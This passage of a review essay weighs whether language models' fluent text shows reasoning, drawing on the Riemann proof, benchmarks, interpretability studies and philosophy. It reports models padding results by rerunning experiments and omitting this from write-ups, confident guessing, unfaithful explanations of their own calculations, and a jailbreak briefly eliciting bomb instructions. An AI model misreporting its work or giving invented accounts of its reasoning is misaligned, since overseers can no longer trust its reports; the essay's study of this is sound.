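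On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and that it proves exactly that statement. Several independently written checking programs also accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he found no errors in his own checks.

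Lean rejects a proof that contains an invalid step, however elegantly the proof is worded. When the proof appeared, Aaronson noted that mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate but none that had one, so an AI proof can evidently look convincing and still be wrong.

The Riemann proof, by contrast, is correct but nearly unreadable. Alpöge released no ordinary paper with it. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge admitted his original figure of 250,000 was a joke. Rubinstein has been using Claude and other models to write a guide for human readers. The second version was 265 pages long but still took the central inequality from the Lean code without proving it.

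Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided Claude for months, and argues that current AI could not have found the proof by itself. He may be right about this proof, although Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. But expert guidance cannot explain all of AI's mathematical results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt.

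### What the record says about fluency

These results refute the claim that a system built on text prediction cannot reason, if reasoning means solving new problems. A model could not have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training text, because none existed. Someone who agrees with Searle can still deny that Claude understands what a prime number is, but can't plausibly say that it only repeats what people have written.

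The results do not refute every criticism of text prediction. Bender and Koller's claim was about models trained *only* to predict text, and the models that won Olympiad medals had also been trained extensively to solve problems.

These results also don't show that fluency produced the reasoning. GPT-3 wrote convincingly in 2020 but was bad at arithmetic. GPT-4o wrote even better but solved only 12% of the contest problems. o1 solved 74%, though its prose was not much better than GPT-4o's. If fluency were enough to produce mathematical reasoning, GPT-4o should have done about as well as o1.

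Learning to predict text still contributed something, because reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. In a 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity*, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with hundreds of attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more. In those models, pretraining had already produced some ability to reason, and reinforcement learning made it more reliable. The models were fairly small, so the result may not apply to the ones that now prove theorems.

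### Good prose, poor results

Fluent writing can still hide weak work outside mathematics. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training language models that would match a recent human invention they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's method was slow, and after adjusting for that, it achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

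A reader of the models' write-ups would have had to check the experiments to discover how little the models had achieved. Both models had repeated nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups explained the methods in detail, although the methods did little and drew heavily on existing work. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue.

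Models also give confident answers to factual questions when they do not know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, on the questions it doesn't get right. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If Astra answered 60 questions out of 100 correctly, it would give a wrong answer to about 24 of the other 40 and decline about 16. Astra is one of the most knowledgeable models, second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it gets right, but it often guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

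Rewarding right answers may contribute to this. In the bulb example, a wrong total and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can only help. But training doesn't have to make a model guess habitually. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 11% for that model and only 4% for Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon.

### Beams that should have collapsed

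Mathematical ability might not carry over to physical problems, where a correctly calculated answer can still describe something that could not exist. In October 2026, Yang and Wang tested 12 models on such problems in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*. They gave the models descriptions of steel beams under load and spinning turbine disks, and asked for several engineering quantities. In about half the problems, the load was more than the beam could bear or the disk was spinning fast enough to burst, so the right response was to report that the problem could not be solved. In separate questions, the models only had to calculate these limits.

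| Model | Limits calculated accurately (of 10) | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 2 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9 | 20 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 20 | 18 |

Opus 5 could calculate the load at which a beam would collapse but almost never rejected a beam loaded past that point. In one case, where the load was 30% over the limit, Opus 5 wrote that the load was too high, then calculated the stress that would remain in the beam after unloading and labelled the problem "solved".

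Yang and Wang next gave Opus 5 a new set of designs, 40 of them impossible. When they asked only whether each load or speed could be reached, it rejected all 40 and made no mistakes on the possible ones. When they asked for full answers, it accepted 21 of the same 40. Its wrong answers therefore did not mean it was unable to judge what was possible.

Yang and Wang tested several explanations. The original wording left out one assumption about the beams, but Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 impossible beams after they added it and said that the figures were exact. Changing the scoring had more effect on the disks. They told the models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost nine and "cannot solve" scored zero, so a model should answer only if it was more than 90% sure. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from five. It may have been responding to the penalty,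 or just to the reminder that it could decline.

The study covers only two kinds of problem, each with a single numerical limit, and three of the newest models had no trouble with the main set. Harder tests now exist. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses 40 unpublished questions from a physics test called CritPt, on which Fable 5.2 ranks first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The firm is also trying out a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. Astra leads with a score of 79, and the best models can already do most of the basic tasks. GPT-3's advice about walking downstairs backwards no longer fairly represents what language models know about the physical world.

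### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Marcus makes a similar point about the Riemann proof. It relied on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years building, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little else.

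Others see signs that the gap is closing. In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his work to AI, which failed every task. He predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. By October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had tested newer models on a wider range of the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The two tests used different tasks, so they do not give an exact rate of progress, but the jobs were open-ended and the change took eight months.

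Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. His prediction allows for a gap in performance between checkable and open-ended tasks. But if he is right, the gap may not last, because AI that is better at AI research could find ways to train models on work that nobody can yet check automatically.

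A program can compare 3,918 with 3,818, but someone has to read a research paper, and a reader may give a high mark to a fluent account of a method that does nothing. A model trained on such marks could learn to be convincing instead of right. Olympiad proofs are an encouraging intermediate case, since they are arguments in ordinary language and models learned to write good ones. But mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof of that length is valid, while researchers often disagree about whether a research idea is good.

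## Do language models use separate mechanisms for fluency and reasoning?

When a model writes that 46 boxes of 83 bulbs hold 3,818 bulbs, a reader can't tell from the sentence whether the network multiplied, recalled the product or made a lucky guess. Block argued that such differences matter. Researchers can investigate these differences directly in a language model because they can read and change every number in the network.

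If the parts of a model that calculate are separate from the parts that build sentences, the model could write well-formed sentences even when the calculating parts failed or played no role. A fluent answer would then not show that the model had used them. The altered version of OLMo-2, which got the sheep sum wrong but still wrote fluently, is an example of such a failure. But one paragraph of output reveals little about how a network organises its abilities.

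### How to find a circuit

Researchers usually study one task at a time and look for its circuit, a small part of the network that can reproduce the network's behaviour on that task by itself. To find a circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects, they need two inputs that differ in one relevant way. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the cabinet" should be followed by "is". They call the first input clean and the second corrupted.

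1. They run the network on the clean input and measure how strongly it favours plural verbs over singular ones.
2. They run it on the corrupted input and save the values that each component passes to later ones.
3. They run the clean input again, but replace the value on one connection with the saved value from the corrupted run. If the network now favours "are" less strongly, that connection was carrying information about number.
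4. They keep the connections with the largest effects and put corrupted values on all the others. If the network still favours "are", the connections they kept form a circuit for agreement.

A large model has too many connections to test one at a time, so researchers estimate the effect of each from a handful of runs:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much the preference for "are" changes when a connection's value changes slightly. A connection scores highly only if its value differs between "key" and "keys" and that difference affects the choice of verb.

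To check a circuit, researchers calculate its faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the whole network's score on the clean input, m_0 is its score on the corrupted input, and m_C is the circuit's score. If the network's score for plural over singular verbs is 0.8 after "keys" and −0.7 after "key", a circuit that scores 0.575 has recovered 85% of the difference.

The rest of the network still runs during the last step, but it runs as if the subject were "key". The circuit therefore contains the parts that tell singular from plural, but not everything the network needs to read English.

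### Five models and ten tasks

Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle used this method in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* to test whether formal and functional competence depend on different circuits. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

Five of the ten tasks were formal. The models had to make verbs agree with subjects, match pronouns to words like "heroine", choose between "ever" and "never", name a category ("Roses are a type of…") and form plurals of invented words such as "trult". In the five functional tasks, they had to work out who received a bottle of water, which object was in which box and what colour a textbook was. They also had to pick a plausible end date for a war that began in 1842 and name a country's capital.

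For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.7% of the network's connections, and the one for colours contained 3%.

They then compared the circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 26 have an overlap of 26/174, or 0.15. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well one task's circuit does another task, for example how well the circuit for capital cities chooses between "is" and "are". A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole network.

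| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

If models had a single language network like the one in the human brain, formal circuits should overlap a lot with each other and very little with functional ones. But they overlapped only slightly more with each other than with functional ones. Overlap was highest between nearly identical tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to (0.43).

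The functional tasks were written in English, which might have made their circuits overlap more with those for the formal tasks. To test this, Hanna and colleagues added sums written only in digits and a task of repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal-task circuits by 0.09 on average. Much of the overlap came from connections between the blocks that process information at each token. These connections appeared in every circuit and ran through the whole depth of the network.

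The results were different for cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit for one task performs another. Circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional tasks, and circuits for functional tasks performed other functional tasks better than formal ones. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed their own group. The division was clearer when they built circuits from individual neurons instead of connections.

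The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, however little it contributes. Suppose a circuit has 100 connections, and ten of them account for most of its performance. A second circuit of the same size that shares only those ten has an overlap of about 0.05 but may do the task fairly well. A third circuit of that size that shares 40 of the other connections has an overlap of 0.25 and may fail completely.

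Hanna and colleagues therefore regard cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure of similarity, which seems right if the question is what a mechanism can do. But the scores are low. A typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the performance on another formal task. These models seem to have many small mechanisms for particular tasks, rather than one system for language and another for reasoning. The mechanisms for grammar do seem to be somewhat similar to one another.

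### Removing the language units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the language network in people. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, each 12 words long, and picked out the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. These units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code.

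In ten models, the researchers then removed the 1% of units most selective for language. Before the removal, Mistral 7B completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Afterwards it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Removing the same number of randomly chosen units left its answer unchanged. Removing even the most selective 0.125% of units clearly lowered the models' scores on grammar tests.

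The same approach worked less well for reasoning. The researchers removed units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic. Only three of ten models did worse on difficult mathematics problems after this than after random units were removed. A similar search for units involved in understanding other people's beliefs succeeded in four models. All the models had 13 billion weights or fewer, so larger ones might have clearer divisions.

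In an EPFL news article by Peterse (2025), Martin Schrimpf, who helped supervise the work, says the team did not test whether a model can still reason without its language units, as S.A. could after his stroke. He suggests that such a model could probably still do well at everything besides language. The paper, however, argues that a model without these units cannot understand its input and so cannot do any task presented in words. S.A. could look at a pattern or a row of digits, but a text-only model receives every problem as text.

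Hanna and colleagues doubt that the experiment found a language network. Some neurons in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a search for large differences in activity is likely to pick them out. Even rounding their values too coarsely can ruin a model. AlKhamissi and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, so the gibberish may come from general damage to the model. The comparison with random neurons does not rule this out, because a random sample would contain few of the unusually large ones.

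### Larger models, studied in 2026

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues reported much stronger evidence of separation. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. As in a circuit study, each problem had two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

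For each task, the researchers found the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the answer, roughly 1,300 to 2,500 in each model. Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two tasks of different kinds shared 3%. The researchers then gave the model a different task and replaced the values of the neurons found for the first task with values from the other version of the new problem.

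| Neurons altered | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Altering the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning lowered scores on the language tasks by only about 0.4 points. This result, which is in the opposite direction from the table's first row, is the most relevant to whether fluent text can hide a failure of reasoning.

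The method might exaggerate the separation. Changing 86 + 15 to 86 + 16 doesn't change the grammar, so a neuron that deals with grammar will have nearly the same value in both versions. Swapping those values would barely affect the answer, even if the model needed that neuron to add. However, Han and colleagues also set the language neurons to zero in one model. This lowered language scores by 8.5 points and other scores by only 0.7, so the separation does not depend entirely on the swap.

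The separation is much weaker beyond the most important neurons. When the comparison covered the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, tasks of the same kind shared 14.1% of them and tasks of different kinds shared 10.2%. Altering the top 5% in one model lowered scores by 43 points on tasks of the same kind and by almost 17 points on the rest. Each ability therefore seems to depend most on specialised neurons, but also on many that it shares with other abilities.

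Han and colleagues also asked one model about two identical rubber bands, one of which had spent several days in a hot car. The intact model correctly said that the heated band would be weaker and would not return fully to its original length. When the researchers set the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons to zero, the model still wrote grammatical English but reached wrong conclusions about the bands. It got the physics right when they zeroed the language neurons instead, but made mistakes in grammar and word forms. This resembles the double dissociation that neurologists look for in patients, but it is a single example, and zeroing so many neurons risks the general damage that Hanna and colleagues warn about.

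Relative to their overlap with other kinds of task, Han's language tasks shared more mechanisms with each other than Hanna's formal tasks did. The choice of tasks may partly explain this. Five of Han's eight language tasks test some form of agreement, such as "this boy" against "those boys". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different types of agreement rely on the same units. Hanna's formal tasks were more varied, and his models were smaller.

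GPT-2 got 77% of the language problems right but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning ones. Its neurons showed a division between language and everything else, but none among the types of reasoning. Divisions among the types of reasoning appeared only in models that could do the tasks, so they probably reflect how those models reason and not just the vocabulary of the questions.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

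The studies so far test which parts of a network matter. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to work out what the parts do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. They built a simplified copy of the network, with components called features that often correspond to a recognisable idea such as "Texas". They traced how the features affected one another, then tested the results by changing the features in the original model.

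Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a model added 36 and 59 without writing out any working. The model used two paths through its network rather than the method children learn at school. One path estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out its last digit. For example, if the first path puts the total between 88 and 97, and the second finds that it ends in 5 because 6 + 9 = 15, the total must be 95.

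When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5 and carrying the 1. The explanation is clear and the method gives 95, but the network did not use that method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to work out its own method for doing it. If so, fluency in explaining a calculation and the ability to do it would come from different parts of the training text.

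The example suggests that a fluent explanation may not be a record of how the model reached its answer. The model may still have been reasoning, since it did calculate the total. People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and then said it was better made.

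In other cases, Claude may not have done the calculation it described. When the researchers asked it for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have calculated the answer, but they found no trace of the calculation inside the network. If they suggested an answer, it sometimes invented steps by working backwards from it. But when it needed the square root of 0.64, they found features for the square root of 64, as its written working implied. These explanations can sound equally convincing, so the researchers needed evidence from inside the network to tell them apart.

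The same tools can show reasoning that never appears in the text. Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that features for Texas became active between the question and the answer. When they suppressed those features and activated ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model was combining two facts, although it also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

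The mechanisms that produce fluent sentences can also interfere with other processes. In one test, a trick question led Claude to start giving instructions for making a bomb. Features that favour grammatical, coherent text pushed it to finish the sentence, and it refused only when it could start a new one.

These findings come from a selected set of cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures a small part of what the network does. The positive results are more reliable than the negative ones. Replacing Texas with California changed the answer as predicted, but a calculation that left no trace may have happened in a part of the network that the method did not capture.

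### What the brain can and cannot tell us about models

The fact that people have separate systems for language and reasoning does not mean that a language model does. Evolution and childhood shaped the human brain, which also has to save energy and fit inside a skull. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its prediction error, whether or not this produces separate systems. Finding out whether a model has them requires examining the model itself.

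Models and brains resemble each other in some ways. Mahowald and colleagues point out that a model's internal activity can help predict how the human language network will respond to new sentences, though they do not claim a one-to-one match. In *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?*, Lei, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models with brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince* and found that a model's middle layers usually predicted brain activity best. The match could arise simply because both respond to the same features of the story. It does not show whether they process those features in the same way or where either one does arithmetic.

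Similar behaviour also doesn't prove similar mechanisms. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave 120 people short puzzles in which they chose the better explanation of two events. Reasoning models tended to write more working for the puzzles that took people longer, even after Arthur adjusted for question length. Arthur presents this as a similarity in effort, not as evidence about mechanisms.

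Han and colleagues go further and suggest that separation may be a general principle of intelligent systems, since it appears in both brains and models. They argue that it keeps abilities from interfering with each other, so that learning something new about physics, for example, doesn't disrupt a network's handling of grammar. This is plausible, and their models show that separation can arise without a need to save energy. But brains and models are only two examples, and they are not fully independent, because the models learned from text that people wrote. Han and colleagues also sorted many of their tasks by the brain network they expected people to use, without scans of people doing those tasks.

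Even if fluency and reasoning shared mechanisms, a fluent model might still be unable to reason. A fast typist may not be able to play a scale on the piano, although both skills use the same fingers. Similarly, reasoning could share most of a network with grammar but also require something extra, which a model could fail to learn even if it learned everything it needs for grammar.

Most of these experiments also required the model to answer immediately, while the models that now solve hard mathematical problems write out their working at length before answering. Writing it uses the mechanisms for producing language, even if other parts of the network do the reasoning. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that the working does not have to be good prose, and Arthur notes that meaningless filler tokens can replace it on some tasks.

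## How strong is fluency as evidence of thinking?

Most people who talk to a language model cannot inspect its network, so they have only its text to go on. How much fluent text should change their minds depends on how often things that think talk fluently and how often things that don't think do so too. Dividing the rate for thinkers by the rate for non-thinkers gives the likelihood ratio, which works on odds:

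odds after the conversation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that whatever is answering their messages can think. (The rates in this example are illustrative.) If thinkers talk fluently 90% of the time and non-thinkers 0.01% of the time, fluency is 9,000 times as likely from a thinker as from a non-thinker. One fluent conversation then raises the odds to 2,250 to 1, which is near certainty. But if thinkers are fluent 95% of the time and non-thinkers 80%, fluency is only about 1.19 times as likely from a thinker, and the probability rises from 20% to about 23%.

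The next table keeps the rate for thinkers at 95% and the starting belief at 20%.

| How often non-thinkers are fluent | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a fluent conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 99.96% |
| 1% | 95 | 96% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 23% |

How often thinkers are fluent hardly affects the result. Even if every thinker were fluent, the figure in the bottom row would rise only from 23% to 24%. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about how often non-thinkers are fluent.

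A low ratio also explains why fluent machines do little to settle arguments about whether they think. At 1.19, fluency raises a sceptic's belief that a machine thinks from 20% to 23%, and an enthusiast's from 80% to 83%. At 9,500, both would end above 99.9%. A lack of fluency would be stronger evidence than fluency, since by the same figures 5% of thinkers and 20% of non-thinkers lack it. It would lower the sceptic's belief from 20% to about 6%.

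### How often do non-thinkers talk?

Fluency is overwhelming evidence of thought if the non-thinkers being considered include every rock and plant, because almost none of them talk. That comparison was reasonable until people built machines to produce fluent text. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives an analogy in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Shoppers in a grocery store can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If they learn that many people have been making convincing fake fruit, and that some of it may be on the shelf, they should no longer trust a glance.

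Similarly, a person who knows they are talking to a language model should ask how often a *language model* that could not think would be fluent. The TinyStories models and GPT-3 wrote well but reasoned poorly or hardly at all, which suggests that such a model would often be fluent, at least on simple subjects.

Nobody can directly measure how many fluent models don't think, because researchers would first have to agree on which models think, and that is the point in dispute. Someone who believes that every fluent model reasons a little will say that fluent non-thinkers don't exist. Researchers can measure the rate for a narrower ability. For example, they can count how many fluent models fail to multiply two-digit numbers, and so find out how strong fluency is as evidence that a model can multiply.

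Further conversations add very little evidence, because a non-thinking model that is fluent in one conversation will almost certainly be fluent in the next. Multiplying the odds by 1.19 for each of twenty fluent conversations would raise belief from 20% to 89%, but only if the conversations were independent. Solving an unfamiliar problem can be much stronger evidence. If fluent thinkers solve a certain problem 60% of the time and fluent non-thinkers 1% of the time, a correct solution raises belief from 23% to about 95%.

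### From conversation to other abilities

The best-known recent argument for machine intelligence relies on this kind of accumulated evidence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues conclude that current language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do. They point out that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous), and no single test is decisive.

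Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the university where they did the work. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which they call the Turing-test level. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

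People who think that general intelligence has arrived argue by inference to the best explanation. A model that only chats well might be imitating conversation. If it also solves new mathematical problems and helps biologists decide what to test next, a sceptic needs a separate explanation for each success, while intelligence would explain them all. This is a good argument, but conversation plays a small part in it, and even those who make it rank fluency lowest among their evidence.

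Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, get much more out of conversation. They start from what they regard as a plain observation. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. If you say that it has credited a book to the wrong philosopher, it acknowledges the mistake and corrects it. They then add a series of connections between mental states:

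1. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it.
2. Anything that knows things believes them.
3. Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
4. Anything that has intentions has goals.
5. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans", but deliberately leave out the question of whether it is conscious.

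The connections are plausible for people, but they also work in reverse. A sceptic who is sure that ChatGPT has no goals can infer that it has no intentions, performs no actions and therefore never answers anyone. Logic alone can't settle which direction is right. Chen and colleagues accept that current models do not form independent goals, but reply that an oracle that speaks only when consulted could still be intelligent. Two arguments for machine intelligence therefore conflict over one of the main connections.

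The argument depends on its opening observation, that the system understood the question. Block's lookup machine would also reply "Paris", and someone chatting with it would "observe" that it understood too. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are also opaque, and that we recognise their minds without probing their neurons or settling a theory of mind. But we have learned from long experience that humans who answer questions usually understand them. An observer has no such experience with a new kind of talker, and is still trying to find out whether its correct answers show understanding.

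Cappelen and Dever are more convincing about mistakes. They describe a "performance–existence fallacy", the error of treating poor performance as evidence that there is no mind at all. Small children invent facts, ignore questions and wander off, yet nobody doubts that they think. Likewise, the wrong total in the sheep problem does not prove that the model cannot reason.

### When no evidence would count

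Some sceptics would not change their minds whatever a machine did. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, describes people who decide in advance that something cannot be intelligent, then reclassify any intelligent behaviour as imitation. Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) about critics who always predict failure just beyond the latest success, which they call "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

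Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry in her teens. In 1772 printers refused to publish it because they did not believe she could have written it, and eighteen prominent men signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet." Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. He stresses that he is comparing patterns of argument, not comparing the wrongs done to enslaved people with anything that happens to machines.

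He also puts the point in terms of probability. Suppose a critic says that real intelligence requires some essence, but that having it makes no difference to what a system does or to what researchers find inside it. Every observation is then equally likely with or without the essence. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so no observation can make it more or less probable that a system has the essence.

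Gilestro says sceptics should name a result that would persuade them, to show that their doubts respond to evidence. Researchers must be able to test for it, it must count equally for a person or an animal, and the sceptic must choose it before seeing the outcome. This is fair, and many sceptics about fluency can easily meet the demand. Someone who says that smooth prose is weak evidence of thinking, but that solving unfamiliar problems would be strong evidence, has named such a result in advance.

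The comparison with Wheatley is also limited. Jefferson had no good alternative explanation for her poems, whereas critics of language models can point to the enormous amount of fluent writing that developers trained the models on. Gilestro accepts that this training is real evidence, and that doubts about agency, bodily experience or the connection between words and things can be reasonable. He objects to critics who use these doubts to dismiss every result without looking at it.

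### Similar answers from different processes

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in Nature, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus look for systems that cope with unfamiliar situations, generalise reliably and pursue goals by themselves. They argue that good answers are weak evidence of these abilities, because very different processes can produce the same answer.

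Their classic example is a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds then sorted pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. Chen and colleagues could reply that sorting photographs is a single task, while their argument depends on success at many unrelated ones. If a pigeon could also discuss the photographs and solve new problems about them, it would be much harder to deny that it could reason about people.

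A more recent study, by Edoardo Loru, Quattrociocchi and others, examined how people and language models judge news outlets. According to Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, the models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts even if the text said the facts were uncertain. The researchers call this "epistemia", meaning that plausible language replaces the weighing of evidence.

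Gilestro describes the same study very differently. He says six models agreed with expert ratings of the outlets 85% to 97% of the time, and people without expertise did no better than chance. He objects that the study presents the models' success as an illusion of knowledge and the people's failure as merely another method.

The two accounts do not fit together well, because if the people were at chance and the models were nearly always right, they cannot have agreed very often. Gilestro's figures make the study a poor example of matching outputs, but they don't resolve the complaint about confidence, because a good judge should be less sure when the evidence is weak, however often the final verdict is right. The models may also have read what others had written about those outlets, in which case a high score would be weak evidence that they can assess an unfamiliar one.

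The study does not support the broader claim that behaviour gives *no* insight into the process behind it, because the researchers found the difference by examining behaviour more closely, including the reasons and confidence that came with each verdict. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite similar tests on medical cases, in which models still gave accurate answers when key information was missing but became unreliable when the cases were changed slightly. Accurate answers without that information are a reason to suspect that the models were not relying on it.

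Their remarks about mathematics are now out of date. They wrote early in 2026 that AI's solutions to open problems mostly recombined known techniques and that some of those problems were obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis is well known. Their point about confidence has held up better, because the best models of late 2026 still differ greatly in how often they guess.

### What text leaves out

The philosopher Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question. He argues that before anyone can show that AI is intelligent, they have to answer a metaphysical question about what its intelligence would consist in and an epistemological one about how we could tell. Chen and colleagues chose to work from clear cases, including Einstein and an imaginary alien, rather than lay down a definition.

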